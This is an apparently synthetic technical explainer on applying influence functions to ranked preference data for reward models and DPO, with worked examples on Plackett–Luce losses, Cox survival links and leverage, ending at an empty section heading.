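# Influence functions for individual responses and prompts in preference data

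## Ranked responses, scores and the effect of removing data

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how a fitted model would change if one piece of its data were missing. They go back at least to Frank Hampel's 1974 work on robust estimation, which was concerned that a single odd observation might greatly change an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to modern machine learning as a way to trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. The preference data discussed here are rankings of alternative answers, which developers use to teach a language model what people like. Rankings complicate the method because annotators judge a response only against other responses.

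### A prompt and its ranked responses

Developers collect preference data for a late stage of training, once the model can already follow instructions. They take a prompt, sample several responses to it, and ask a person (or, often, another model) to put the responses in order. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the annotator ranks three responses like this:

1. Air scatters sunlight, and it scatters blue light more than red.
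2. Air scatters sunlight.
3. The sky reflects the colour of the sea.

The top response explains the colour, the middle one is true but incomplete, and the last is false. Below, response m is the one ranked m-th, where 1 is best, and a ranked list is a prompt's K responses in order. Many public datasets have K = 2, a preference pair with one "chosen" and one "rejected" response, but some lists are longer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says OpenAI's InstructGPT project used 4 to 9 responses per prompt.

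A model learns from such a list by way of a score, a number $s_m$ for each response. One way to get a score is to train a reward model. This is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which outputs a single number for a prompt and a response together. For a pair, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons turns two scores into a probability that the annotator prefers response 1,

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

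and training minimises the loss $\ell = -\log \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$, summed over the dataset. (For longer lists the Plackett–Luce model does the same job, treating a ranking as repeated choice of the best response left.) Only differences between scores matter. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probability where it was. The finished reward model then grades the language model's outputs during reinforcement learning.

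Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of the reinforcement learning stage, which is to earn high reward $r$ while paying a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy for that goal has a closed form, $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response and $Z(x)$ a normalising sum over every possible response. Solving for the reward gives

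$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Estimating $Z(x)$ is very expensive. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels from any difference between two responses to the same prompt, and differences are all that the Bradley–Terry model uses. What is left can serve as the score:

$$s_m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_m\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_m\mid x)}.$$

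The same loss now trains the policy itself, whose parameters are $\theta$. The argument carries over to Plackett–Luce rankings of more than two responses.

The other quantity needed is the score gradient $g_m$, the derivative of $s_m$ with respect to the parameters. It has one entry per parameter and describes how the score of response m moves when the parameters move. In a reward model it comes from backpropagation through the linear layer and the network below. In DPO it is $\beta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_m\mid x)$, since the reference model is frozen and contributes nothing. For a pair, the loss has the gradient

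$$\nabla \ell = -\bigl(1-\sigma(s_1-s_2)\bigr)\,(g_1-g_2).$$

Each training step moves against this gradient and so widens the gap between the two scores. The step is large when the model gives the annotator's order a low probability and close to zero when that probability is near 1. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

The arithmetic below uses a model with a single parameter, $\theta$. Each response about the sky has one feature, the number of correct steps in its explanation, and the three values are 2, 1 and 0. The score is $\theta$ times the feature, so the score gradient is the feature itself. Suppose that training on the full dataset, which includes this prompt and others, ended at $\theta = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

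| Response | Feature, also $g_m$ | Score $s_m$ | $\exp(s_m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full explanation) | 2 | 1.386 | 4 |
| 2 (partial explanation) | 1 | 0.693 | 2 |
| 3 (false) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At that point, the total loss over the whole dataset has curvature (second derivative) H = 5.

### The leave-one-out effect and how to estimate it

Train a model on all the data and call the result $\hat\theta$. Take out item i, train again, and call the result $\hat\theta_{-i}$. The leave-one-out effect of the item is

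$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta,$$

the parameters without the item minus the parameters with it. Every effect in what follows has this sign. A positive number means that removal raises the quantity in question.

Measuring the effect directly requires one training run per item. The preference set for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), holds 378,000 pairs, according to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by the interpretability company Goodfire. Running DPO once for each pair would be impractical. In a neural network, the result also depends on where the second run starts. Rohit and Laird (2024), in *Importance of training data points*, distinguish between a cold start, which uses random parameters, and a warm start, which uses $\hat\theta$. Both end in the same place with a smooth convex loss, but not necessarily with a neural network.

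The influence function replaces the second run with a derivative. Suppose that the total loss is a sum with one term per item, $L(\theta) = \sum_j \ell_j(\theta)$. Put a weight $w$ on term i, so that $w = 1$ gives the original loss and $w = 0$ gives the loss without the item:

$$L(\theta, w) = L(\theta) - (1-w)\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

Write $\theta(w)$ for the parameters that minimise this. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $w$

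$$\nabla L(\theta(w)) - (1-w)\,\nabla \ell_i(\theta(w)) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $w$, and remembering that $\theta(w)$ moves as well, gives

$$\bigl[\nabla^2 L - (1-w)\nabla^2 \ell_i\bigr]\,\frac{d\theta}{dw} + \nabla \ell_i = 0.$$

At $w = 1$ the bracket is just the curvature matrix $H = \nabla^2 L$, and therefore $d\theta/dw = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i$. Removing the item takes $w$ from 1 down to 0, a change of −1. If the derivative stays roughly constant on the way,

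$$\hat\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta \;\approx\; H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The sign follows from the gradients of the loss terms, which sum to zero at the trained model. Removing item $i$ leaves a gradient of $-\nabla \ell_i$, so a step downhill on the remaining loss goes along $+\nabla \ell_i$, which increases the removed item's own loss. Dividing by the curvature sets the length of the step. The curvature is high where the other data constrain the parameters tightly, so the shift there is small. Koh and Liang use the average loss and add a small extra weight to the item, so their formula has a minus sign and needs a factor of 1/n at the end, but it gives the same estimate.

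If the dataset also contains a preference pair whose chosen response has feature 1 and whose rejected response has feature 0, the model gives the annotator's order a probability of σ(ln 2) = 2/3. The gradient of the pair's loss is therefore −(1 − 2/3)(1 − 0) = −1/3. Dividing this by H = 5 shows that removing the pair should shift $\theta$ by −1/15. Another pair has the same features, but its annotator clicked the wrong button and chose the response with feature 0. Its gradient is +2/3, so removing it should shift $\theta$ by +2/15. The mistaken pair has twice the effect because the model gives its annotator's order a probability of only 1/3.

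The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss is smooth and strictly convex there, so that $H$ has an inverse. Language models meet neither condition. Developers usually stop training early, and because only score differences count, a parameter that adds a constant to every score has no curvature. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small positive number to each diagonal entry of $H$. To test how much these violations matter, Koh and Liang compared the predicted and actual effects of removing data. The two matched closely for logistic regression on handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, their correlation was still 0.86, with damping added and each retraining started from the trained parameters. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and the result may not hold for models a million times larger. *From Reweighting to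 Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

### From parameters to a target quantity

Hardly anyone cares about a shift in parameters for its own sake. The interesting thing is some number $f(\theta)$ that depends on them, the target quantity: the loss on held-out preferences, say, or the probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule,

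$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The target here is the loss on a correctly labelled held-out pair with features 1 and 0, and the gradient of this loss is −1/3. Removing the sound training pair changes the held-out loss by (−1/3)(−1/15) = +1/45, so that pair was helping. Removing the mistaken pair changes it by (−1/3)(2/15) = −2/45, so that pair was doing harm. Published work often uses the opposite signs. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of giving an item more weight, and in its tables of harm and benefit a positive number marks a harmful pair.

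The choice of target determines what the influence estimate measures. To find annotators' bias towards long responses, Min and colleagues used the loss on 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was both helpful and short. To find a bias towards flattery, they used 171 pairs whose chosen responses were helpful and objective. A training pair that looks harmless when measured against one of these sets can look damaging against the other.

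### Why anyone would want to know

Mistaken labels are the most obvious reason to check individual items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels in common preference datasets between a minor fraction and nearly 50%. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped labels at random before training reward models. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses fell by half only after they had swapped about 16% of the labels for one model and 33% for another. A check on the model as a whole may therefore miss many wrong labels, so somebody has to look at individual items. Influence can be used to decide where to start. Human annotators reviewed 100 real pairs that Min and colleagues had flagged, and judged 47 of them mislabelled.

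People also want to trace a learned bias to the data that caused it. During DPO, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Goodfire ranked the training pairs by their likely responsibility for this behaviour, using the model's internal activations and not influence functions, and found that retraining without the top 30,000 reduced the behaviour by 63%. Tracing can also uncover behaviours that nobody would have thought to test for. Ai2 describes a cluster of fan-fiction prompts in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish; preference training had made the model more likely to write those stories.

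*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later model, OLMo-3-7B, abandoned correct answers under pressure from the user 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after it. The preference data contained no overt examples of this, and filtering out as many as 60,000 pairs with Goodfire's method had only a weak effect. In the formula above, the estimated shifts from separate items add up, so a hundred thousand items with negligible influence each can have a large effect together, and searching for the single worst item would then find nothing useful.

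The remaining reason to compute influence is to choose training data. Many developers filter preference data by outside measures of quality. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for example, drops pairs whose rejected response gets the higher reward score. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that such filters treat quality as a property of the data alone and overlook the model, the training configuration and the objective. This objection seems right, and influence is one way to address it, since both $H$ and the gradients are computed from a particular trained model. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses influence to prune a dataset of roughly 8,500 pairs of short summaries, with 100 validation pairs for estimating influence.

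### What counts as one item

The discussion so far assumes that the loss has a term for each item. This is true for prompts. The prompt "Why is the sky blue?", its three responses and their ranking together contribute one term to the loss, so deleting the prompt removes only that term.

Often, however, only one response is suspect. The annotator may have placed two responses sensibly and misjudged the third, or one source of responses may be bad throughout. Twenty different models wrote the responses in OLMo 2's preference data, and Goodfire cut the harmful behaviour by 84% by leaving out responses from the four worst. We may therefore want to know how the answer about the sea alone affected the trained model. Deleting that answer also removes two of the annotator's judgments, that the full explanation is better than it and that the partial one is. The judgment between the two explanations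 stays. In a preference pair, deleting either response removes the only judgment, because the other response has nothing left to be compared with.

*A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) describes the same difficulty in search engines, where a model learns to rank documents for a query. The ranking loss is a sum over queries but not over documents. We can still define the leave-one-out effect of a document or a response by deleting it, retraining the model and comparing the results. But neither has its own term in the loss, and the derivation of the influence function began by reducing the weight of such a term.

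## How the likelihood of a ranking breaks into parts

An annotator can rank K responses by picking the best one, then the best of those left, and so on until nothing remains. The Plackett–Luce model describes every ranking in this way, whether or not the annotator really worked from the top down. Each pick is a stage. By stage k the responses in places 1 to k − 1 have gone, and the annotator picks response m from the rest with probability

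$$p_{k,m} = \frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}, \qquad m \ge k.$$

Response k is by definition the one picked at stage k, so the probability of the whole ranking is a product with one factor per stage:

$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,k} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

The last factor is always 1 because only one response is left, so a ranking of K responses contains K − 1 real choices. With K = 2, the product is $e^{s_1}/(e^{s_1}+e^{s_2})$, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

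For the three answers about the sky, the values of $\exp(s_m)$ were 4, 2 and 1.

| Stage | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | −log of the winner's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0.560 |
| 2 | gone | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.405 |
| 3 | gone | gone | 1 | 0 |

The likelihood of the annotator's ranking is 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 0.38, and the loss is ln(21/8) = 0.965. The reverse ranking has probability 1/21 and a loss of 3.04, the largest loss among the six possible orders. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, prove that for a list of any length, the loss is greatest when the ranking runs from the lowest score to the highest.

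Ernst Zermelo published the version of the model for pairs in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). The version for longer rankings rests on an axiom that Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018, *Modelling rankings in R*). In the table, the odds of response 2 against response 3 are 2 to 1 at stage 1, when the full explanation is still available, and 2 to 1 again at stage 2.

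Under Plackett–Luce, if a response is deleted, the ranking of the others still has a likelihood of the same form. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) gives the formula for the ranking of any subset of the items, and it is the Plackett–Luce formula with the same scores. In the example, deleting the false answer leaves responses 1 and 2. Three of the six possible orders of all three responses put response 1 above response 2, and their probabilities are 8/21, 4/21 and 2/21. These add up to 2/3, exactly what the Bradley–Terry model gives for scores with exponentials 4 and 2. Other models of rankings are also in use. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) mentions a training method that allows Mallows-type models, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it lies from a central one. The split into stages below applies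 only to Plackett–Luce.

### Where the loss adds up

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum. For prompt i,

$$\ell_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Bigl[\, \log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j} \;-\; s_k \Bigr],$$

and the loss for the whole dataset is $L = \sum_i \ell_i$.

The loss is a sum over prompts because it assumes that, once the scores are fixed, the rankings of responses to different prompts are independent. This is not quite true of real data, since one annotator who prefers long answers may rank the responses to hundreds of prompts. But developers minimise the sum anyway, and an influence function describes the loss they minimised. The responses to prompt i appear only in $\ell_i$, so deleting the prompt removes only that term.

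The loss for a prompt is the sum of the losses at each stage. Each stage is an ordinary classification problem in which the right answer is the response the annotator picked and the wrong answers are the other responses not yet ranked. In the example, the two stages that involve a choice contribute 0.560 and 0.405.

The loss is not a sum of terms that each depend on a single response. Response m is chosen at stage m, but its score also appears in the denominator of every earlier stage, where it was available and not chosen. The false answer about the sea is chosen only at the last stage, when no other responses remain, but its score affects the two earlier stages through ln(4 + 2 + 1) and ln(2 + 1). The first of these, ln 7, cannot be split into three terms that depend separately on the 4, the 2 and the 1.

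A second derivative makes this precise. If the loss were a sum of separate functions, one for each response's score, then differentiating it by $s_1$ and then by $s_3$ would give zero. It actually gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial s_1\, \partial s_3} = -\,p_{1,1}\,p_{1,3} = -\frac{4}{7}\cdot\frac{1}{7} = -\frac{4}{49}.$$

For responses 2 and 3, which are compared at two stages, the figure is −2/49 − 2/9, or about −0.26. The gradient on one response's score therefore depends on the scores of the other responses, and in this sense a ranking loss is non-decomposable.

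### The same loss in DPO

The normalising term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels when DPO compares two responses, also cancels at every stage of a longer list. Adding it to every score multiplies every exponential by $Z(x)^\beta$, so that

$$\frac{Z(x)^\beta\, e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} Z(x)^\beta\, e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

The factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator at each stage, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that any shift that depends only on the prompt leaves the probability of every ranking unchanged. The listwise DPO loss is then the formula for $\ell_i$ evaluated with the DPO scores. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses this loss to train on ranked chains of video captions.

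The cancellation works only if all the responses at a stage answer the same prompt. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) point out in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that their theory of reward models would also cover comparisons between responses to different prompts. But in DPO, such a comparison would leave two different values of $Z(x)$ in the fraction.

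### A ranking as survival data

Statisticians also meet this likelihood in medicine. Survival analysis studies the time until some event, such as a patient's death or relapse. Its basic quantity is the hazard, the rate at which the event happens at time t among subjects who have not had it yet. In 1972 David Cox proposed a model in which subject m has the hazard

$$h_m(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{s_m},$$

where the baseline $h_0(t)$ is common to everyone and the score $s_m$ depends on the subject's characteristics. Suppose that one event happens at time t. The subjects who could have had it are the risk set, R. The probability that it happened to subject m and not to another member of R is

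$$\frac{h_0(t)\,e^{s_m}}{\sum_{j \in R} h_0(t)\,e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_m}}{\sum_{j \in R} e^{s_j}}.$$

The baseline cancels, and multiplying these fractions over all the events gives Cox's partial likelihood, which depends on the order of the events but not on the time between them. For a single list, its formula is the same as the Plackett–Luce likelihood.

| Survival analysis | Preference data |
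|---|---|
| Subject | Response |
| Time of the event | Place in the ranking, with the best response earliest |
| Risk set | Responses that the annotator has not yet picked |
| Stratum | Prompt |

A stratum is a group of subjects with its own baseline, such as the patients of one hospital. The likelihood compares each subject only with others in the same stratum. When each prompt is a stratum, its baseline absorbs any factor its responses share, including $Z(x)^\beta$ from DPO.

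Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, extends the link between Cox and Plackett–Luce models to reward models and DPO, and describes the Cox–Plackett–Luce link as relatively little known. That may be true among AI researchers, but Turner and colleagues credit Allison and Christakis with showing in 1994 that software for Cox models can fit rankings, and the statistics package Stata has a command that does so. For pairs, Hamilton and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Su and Zhou that treats each match as its own stratum. The link matters for influence because deleting a response from a ranked list is the same problem as deleting a patient from a stratified Cox model.

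In Nagpal's text, the response with the highest utility ranks first, but in the formula, the event with the lowest value comes first. The two agree when less is better, as with the running time of generated code, one of Nagpal's examples, but not for a five-point rating. With pairs, the mismatch only flips the sign of the scores, but with longer lists, picking the worst response first is a different model from picking the best first. For the sky scores, the order 1, 3, 2 has probability 4/21 if annotators pick from the top, and 8/35 if they pick from the bottom with the signs of the scores reversed.

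The right match follows from another description of the Plackett–Luce model, which *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2021) uses to speed up computation. If we add independent standard Gumbel noise to each score $s_m$ to get a utility $u_m$, and sort the responses by utility from highest to lowest, the order follows the Plackett–Luce model. The time $T_m = e^{-u_m}$ then has an exponential distribution with constant hazard $e^{s_m}$, and the response with the highest utility has the earliest time.

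### What proportional hazards assume

Cox's model assumes proportional hazards, meaning that the ratio of two hazards is $e^{s_a - s_b}$ at every moment. For rankings, this means that one response's advantage over another is the same near the top of the list as near the bottom, which is Luce's axiom. It also means that the response with the larger $s$ is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given quality threshold.

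Responses that divide people break this rule. Suppose half of all annotators rank response A first of three and half rank it last, while B and C are equally good. A then has a one in two chance of coming first and a one in two chance of beating B, and no set of scores fits both. An exponential score of 2 for A and 1 for each of the others gives A the right chance of first place, but the model then puts A last only one time in six and has A beating B two times in three. Equal scores get the comparison with B right but put A first only a third of the time.

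Nagpal expects Plackett–Luce models to misjudge preferences on polarising topics for this reason, but offers no experiment. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) reports a relevant one, in which simulated annotators each favoured either concise or informative answers and were nearly indifferent between answers of the same type. A reward model picked the preferred response about 70% of the time when trained on pairs, but less than 50% of the time when trained on queries with four responses. In the second case, it also tended to score GPT-3.5's responses above GPT-4's, although most of the simulated annotators favoured GPT-4. This can happen when similar answers split the vote. If 60% of people want an informative answer and they choose among three informative answers and one concise one, each informative answer comes first 20% of the time and the concise one 40%.

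The simulation was built to expose the flaw and does not show how common such lists are in real data. The assumption still affects how to interpret an influence estimate. If a minority of annotators sincerely prefers another style, their rankings have a low probability under the model, just as rankings made by clicking the wrong button do.

### Breaking a ranking into pairs

Many developers avoid the listwise loss and turn each ranking into pairs. A list of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 of them, so 6 for a list of four and 36 for a list of nine. The loss is then a sum of Bradley–Terry terms,

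$$\ell_{\text{pairs}} = \sum_{a<b} -\log \sigma(s_a - s_b).$$

For the sky example, the three pairs have probabilities 2/3, 4/5 and 2/3, and the loss is 1.034 instead of 0.965.

This loss is a sum over pairs of responses, so deleting a response removes the K − 1 terms that contain it and leaves the others unchanged. Each term involves two responses, so the loss still does not split into a separate term for each response.

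However, the sum treats the pairs as independent, which they are not. An annotator who ranks 1 above 2 and 2 above 3 must also rank 1 above 3. Three independent judgments would have eight possible outcomes, and two of those are cycles, in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, or the reverse. With the sky scores, the cycles have a combined probability of 8/45, about 18%, although no ranking can contain one. Treating the pairs as independent also overstates how much evidence a prompt supplies. At $\theta = \ln 2$, the curvature of the pairwise loss for this prompt is 1.08, while that of the Plackett–Luce loss is 0.75.

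*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that the reward model overfitted after a single pass when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, because each response could appear in K − 1 separate updates. The team instead put all the pairs from a prompt in a single update. This considerably improved accuracy on held-out data and took less computation, since the model had to process each response only once. The team also averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs. Lambert notes that prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate the total. A list of nine responses, for example, would count six times as much as a list of four.

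Averaging complicates deletion, however. A list of four responses has six pairs, each with a weight of 1/6. Deleting one response leaves three pairs, each with a weight of 1/3 if the code recomputes the average. The deletion then doubles the weight of comparisons that did not involve the deleted response. Anyone measuring the influence of a response under this loss has to decide whether to include that side effect.

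Zhu and colleagues compared the pairwise loss with the full likelihood in theory, assuming that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that scores are linear in fixed features. Both methods recover the true parameters as the data grow, but the full likelihood has the smaller variance in the limit. Their guarantee for finite samples looks better for the pairwise loss, which they attribute to a loose analysis of the full likelihood. A neural network trained on real rankings meets neither assumption, so the result is a reason to prefer the full likelihood but doesn't prove that it works better in practice.

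The guarantee also depends on using all the pairs. Han (2018) warns in *DATELINE* that breaking up rankings poorly leads to inconsistent estimates, which stay wrong however much data there is. Keeping only pairs of neighbours in the ranking causes this problem. With the sky scores, response 1 is directly above response 2 in 10/21 of rankings and directly below it in 29/105, so the odds come out as 50 to 29 instead of 2 to 1. Keeping only the best and worst responses makes the odds too high. Response 1 is first and response 3 last in 8/21 of rankings, and the reverse happens in 1/21. A model trained on those pairs would learn odds of 8 to 1 for the full explanation over the false one, when the true odds are 4 to 1.

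### Partial rankings and stored data

Annotators often give less than a full ranking. If they name only the best response, the likelihood is just the stage 1 factor (4/7 in the example), and the data contain no information about the order of the rest. *STAIF* (2026) trains this way, using DPO scores and comparing one good response with several unranked bad ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on preference tuning, also used this kind of data, in the form of four-way comparisons. Its authors agreed with each other on about 60% of these comparisons, compared with 25% for random guessing.

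When annotators rank the top few responses and leave the others unordered, the unranked ones stay in every denominator because annotators could have chosen them but preferred others. Responses that annotators never saw do not belong in any denominator. Turner and colleagues found that most software for these models handles only one of the two cases, so users may want to check which one a program handles.

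Ties within a group make the likelihood harder to break into parts. If the annotator puts both correct explanations above the false one without ordering them, the likelihood is the sum over the two possible orders, 8/21 + 8/35 = 64/105. The logarithm of this sum does not split into one term per stage. The number of orders also grows factorially with the size of the tied group, and Ma and colleagues note that a group of 20 has more than 10^18. Their method replaces the sum with a numerical integral for each group.

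Many current tools train only on pairs of responses, not on longer rankings. NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL*, part of the manual for its training library, describes a format that stores a list of responses with a rank for each, starting from 0 for the best. The format could hold nine responses, but DPO training accepts only two. NVIDIA's *Reward Model Training in NeMo RL* describes the same format and limit. According to Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models*, Google's tuning service uses scores instead of ranks, and each example must have exactly one preferred response, scored 1, and one dispreferred response, scored 0.

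Some developers collect only pairs. NVIDIA's *Generate Preference Data for DPO* gives a recipe in which a model writes two responses to each prompt at different levels of randomness, and a language model judges which is better. Others collect more responses and then select from them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of five hypotheses each. The team turned the ratings into pairs but left some out to prevent overfitting. It is unclear how often developers cut longer lists down to pairs. When they do, the prompt's term in the loss covers only the responses they kept, and an influence estimate computed from the trained model cannot assign any effect to the rest.

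## The effect of removing a whole prompt

The loss has one term per prompt, so the influence formula derived earlier applies as it stands: removing prompt i shifts the parameters by about $H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$. The gradient comes from differentiating $\ell_i$ stage by stage. Each stage contributes the score gradient of the winner minus the average score gradient of the responses still available, weighted by their probabilities of being picked:

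$$\nabla \ell_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\bigl(g_k - \bar g_k\bigr), \qquad \bar g_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K} p_{k,j}\,g_j.$$

The last stage drops out because the only remaining response is its own average. Any other stage contributes little if the model already expected the annotator's pick, or if the available responses have nearly the same score gradient. (Collecting the terms by response instead of by stage gives the residuals, which come later.)

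In the sky example, the winner at stage 1 has a score gradient of 2, and the weighted average is 2 × 4/7 + 1 × 2/7 = 10/7, so the difference is 4/7. At stage 2 the winner's gradient is 1 and the average is 2/3, so the difference is 1/3. The differences sum to 19/21, or 0.905, and the gradient of the prompt's loss is −0.905. Dividing by H = 5 gives a shift of −0.181. Without this prompt, $\theta$ would fall from 0.693 to about 0.512, and correct steps in an explanation would count for less. The loss on the held-out pair used earlier, whose gradient is −1/3, would rise by about 0.060, nearly three times the 0.022 rise from removing the correctly labelled training pair.

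### The prompt's own curvature

The calculation above divides by 5, the curvature of the whole dataset. Removing the prompt also removes its contribution to that curvature, so the remaining data have a curvature below 5. Dividing by 5 therefore makes the estimate too small.

To correct this, expand the loss without the prompt, $L - \ell_i$, to second order around the trained parameters. Since $\nabla L = 0$ there, its gradient is $-\nabla\ell_i$. Its curvature is $H - H_i$, where $H_i$ is the prompt's own curvature. For a shift $\delta$,

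$$L(\hat\theta+\delta)-\ell_i(\hat\theta+\delta) \approx \text{constant} - \nabla\ell_i^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top (H-H_i)\,\delta,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta \approx (H-H_i)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i .$$

This is a single step of Newton's method, starting from the trained model and heading for the minimum of the remaining loss. If the scores are linear in the parameters, $H_i$ is the variance of the score gradients at each stage, summed over stages:

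$$H_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{j=k}^{K} p_{k,j}\,(g_j-\bar g_k)(g_j-\bar g_k)^\top .$$

In a neural network the scores themselves curve as well, which adds a term that the common Gauss–Newton approximation leaves out.

For the sky prompt, the two variances are 26/49 and 2/9, so its curvature is their sum, 0.753. The rest of the data contribute a curvature of 4.247, so the shift becomes −0.905/4.247 = −0.213, about 18% larger than the first estimate.

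The Newton step would be exact for a quadratic loss, but the curvature of a ranking loss changes as the parameters move. Suppose, for example, that the rest of the dataset consists of pairs with features 1 and 0, some in the right order and some reversed, in the mix that gives H = 5 and a minimum at ln 2. Retraining without the sky prompt then shifts $\theta$ by −0.206. The Newton step overshoots this shift slightly, but its error is less than a third of the first-order estimate's.

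### Leverage

With one parameter, the Newton step is the first-order estimate divided by 1 − h, where $h = H_i/H$ is the prompt's share of the curvature, or its leverage. Here h is 0.753/5 = 0.151. When a prompt has high leverage, little else constrains the model there, so the model can shift a long way to fit that prompt.

*Influence Sketching* (Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definition of leverage in linear regression. For a data point with features $x_i$, it is $h_i = x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$, where $X$ holds the features of the whole dataset. Leverage always lies between 0 and 1, and it is large for points far from the others in a direction where the data vary little. The exact effect of deleting a point contains the factor $1/(1-h_i)$. Cook's distance, a classical summary of influence, is proportional to the squared prediction error times $h_i/(1-h_i)^2$,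 so a point is influential only if it has both a poor fit and some leverage. Wojnowicz and colleagues approximated this measure for a malware classifier trained on about two million files. Deleting a random tenth of the training files lowered its accuracy only from 99.47% to 99.45%, but deleting the same number of high-scoring files lowered it to 90.24%.

A ranked list needs more than one number, because its responses can pull the parameters in several directions. Stack the K score gradients as the rows of a matrix $G$. Let $W$ be the K-by-K matrix of second derivatives of $\ell_i$ with respect to the scores, whose entry for responses 1 and 3 was −4/49. For linear scores $H_i = G^\top W G$, and the leverage becomes a K-by-K block,

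$$\Lambda_i = W\,G H^{-1} G^\top .$$

Write $a$ for the vector of derivatives $\partial\ell_i/\partial s_m$, so that $\nabla\ell_i = G^\top a$. A standard matrix identity, due to Woodbury, then turns the Newton step into

$$(H-H_i)^{-1}\nabla\ell_i = H^{-1}G^\top\,(I-\Lambda_i)^{-1}a .$$

The calculation requires one product with $H^{-1}$ for each response and the inverse of a K-by-K matrix, but it doesn't require inverting a new matrix the size of the model. The first-order estimate requires only one product with $H^{-1}$ for the whole prompt.

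Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so the block has at most K − 1 nonzero eigenvalues. They lie between 0 and 1 as long as the remaining loss is convex at the trained parameters. For a preference pair there is just one,

$$h = p(1-p)\,(g_1-g_2)^\top H^{-1}(g_1-g_2), \qquad p=\sigma(s_1-s_2),$$

which is the usual leverage for logistic regression, applied to the difference between two responses. The correctly labelled training pair has h = 0.044, so its correction is under 5%. With a pair, the correction only lengthens the shift. With a longer list, it can also turn the shift, because some directions have more leverage than others.

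Leverage also indicates when the correction is worth making. The matrices $H^{-1}H_i$ sum to the identity over the dataset, so total leverage equals the number of parameters, d, and the average over n prompts is d/n. This average is negligible for a reward model that trains only a few hundred weights on a hundred thousand prompts. When every parameter of a language model is trained, parameters far outnumber prompts, and without damping many prompts could have leverage close to 1. Damping lowers leverage, so a prompt's leverage in such a model depends heavily on how much damping the analyst chose.

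### Rescaled influence functions

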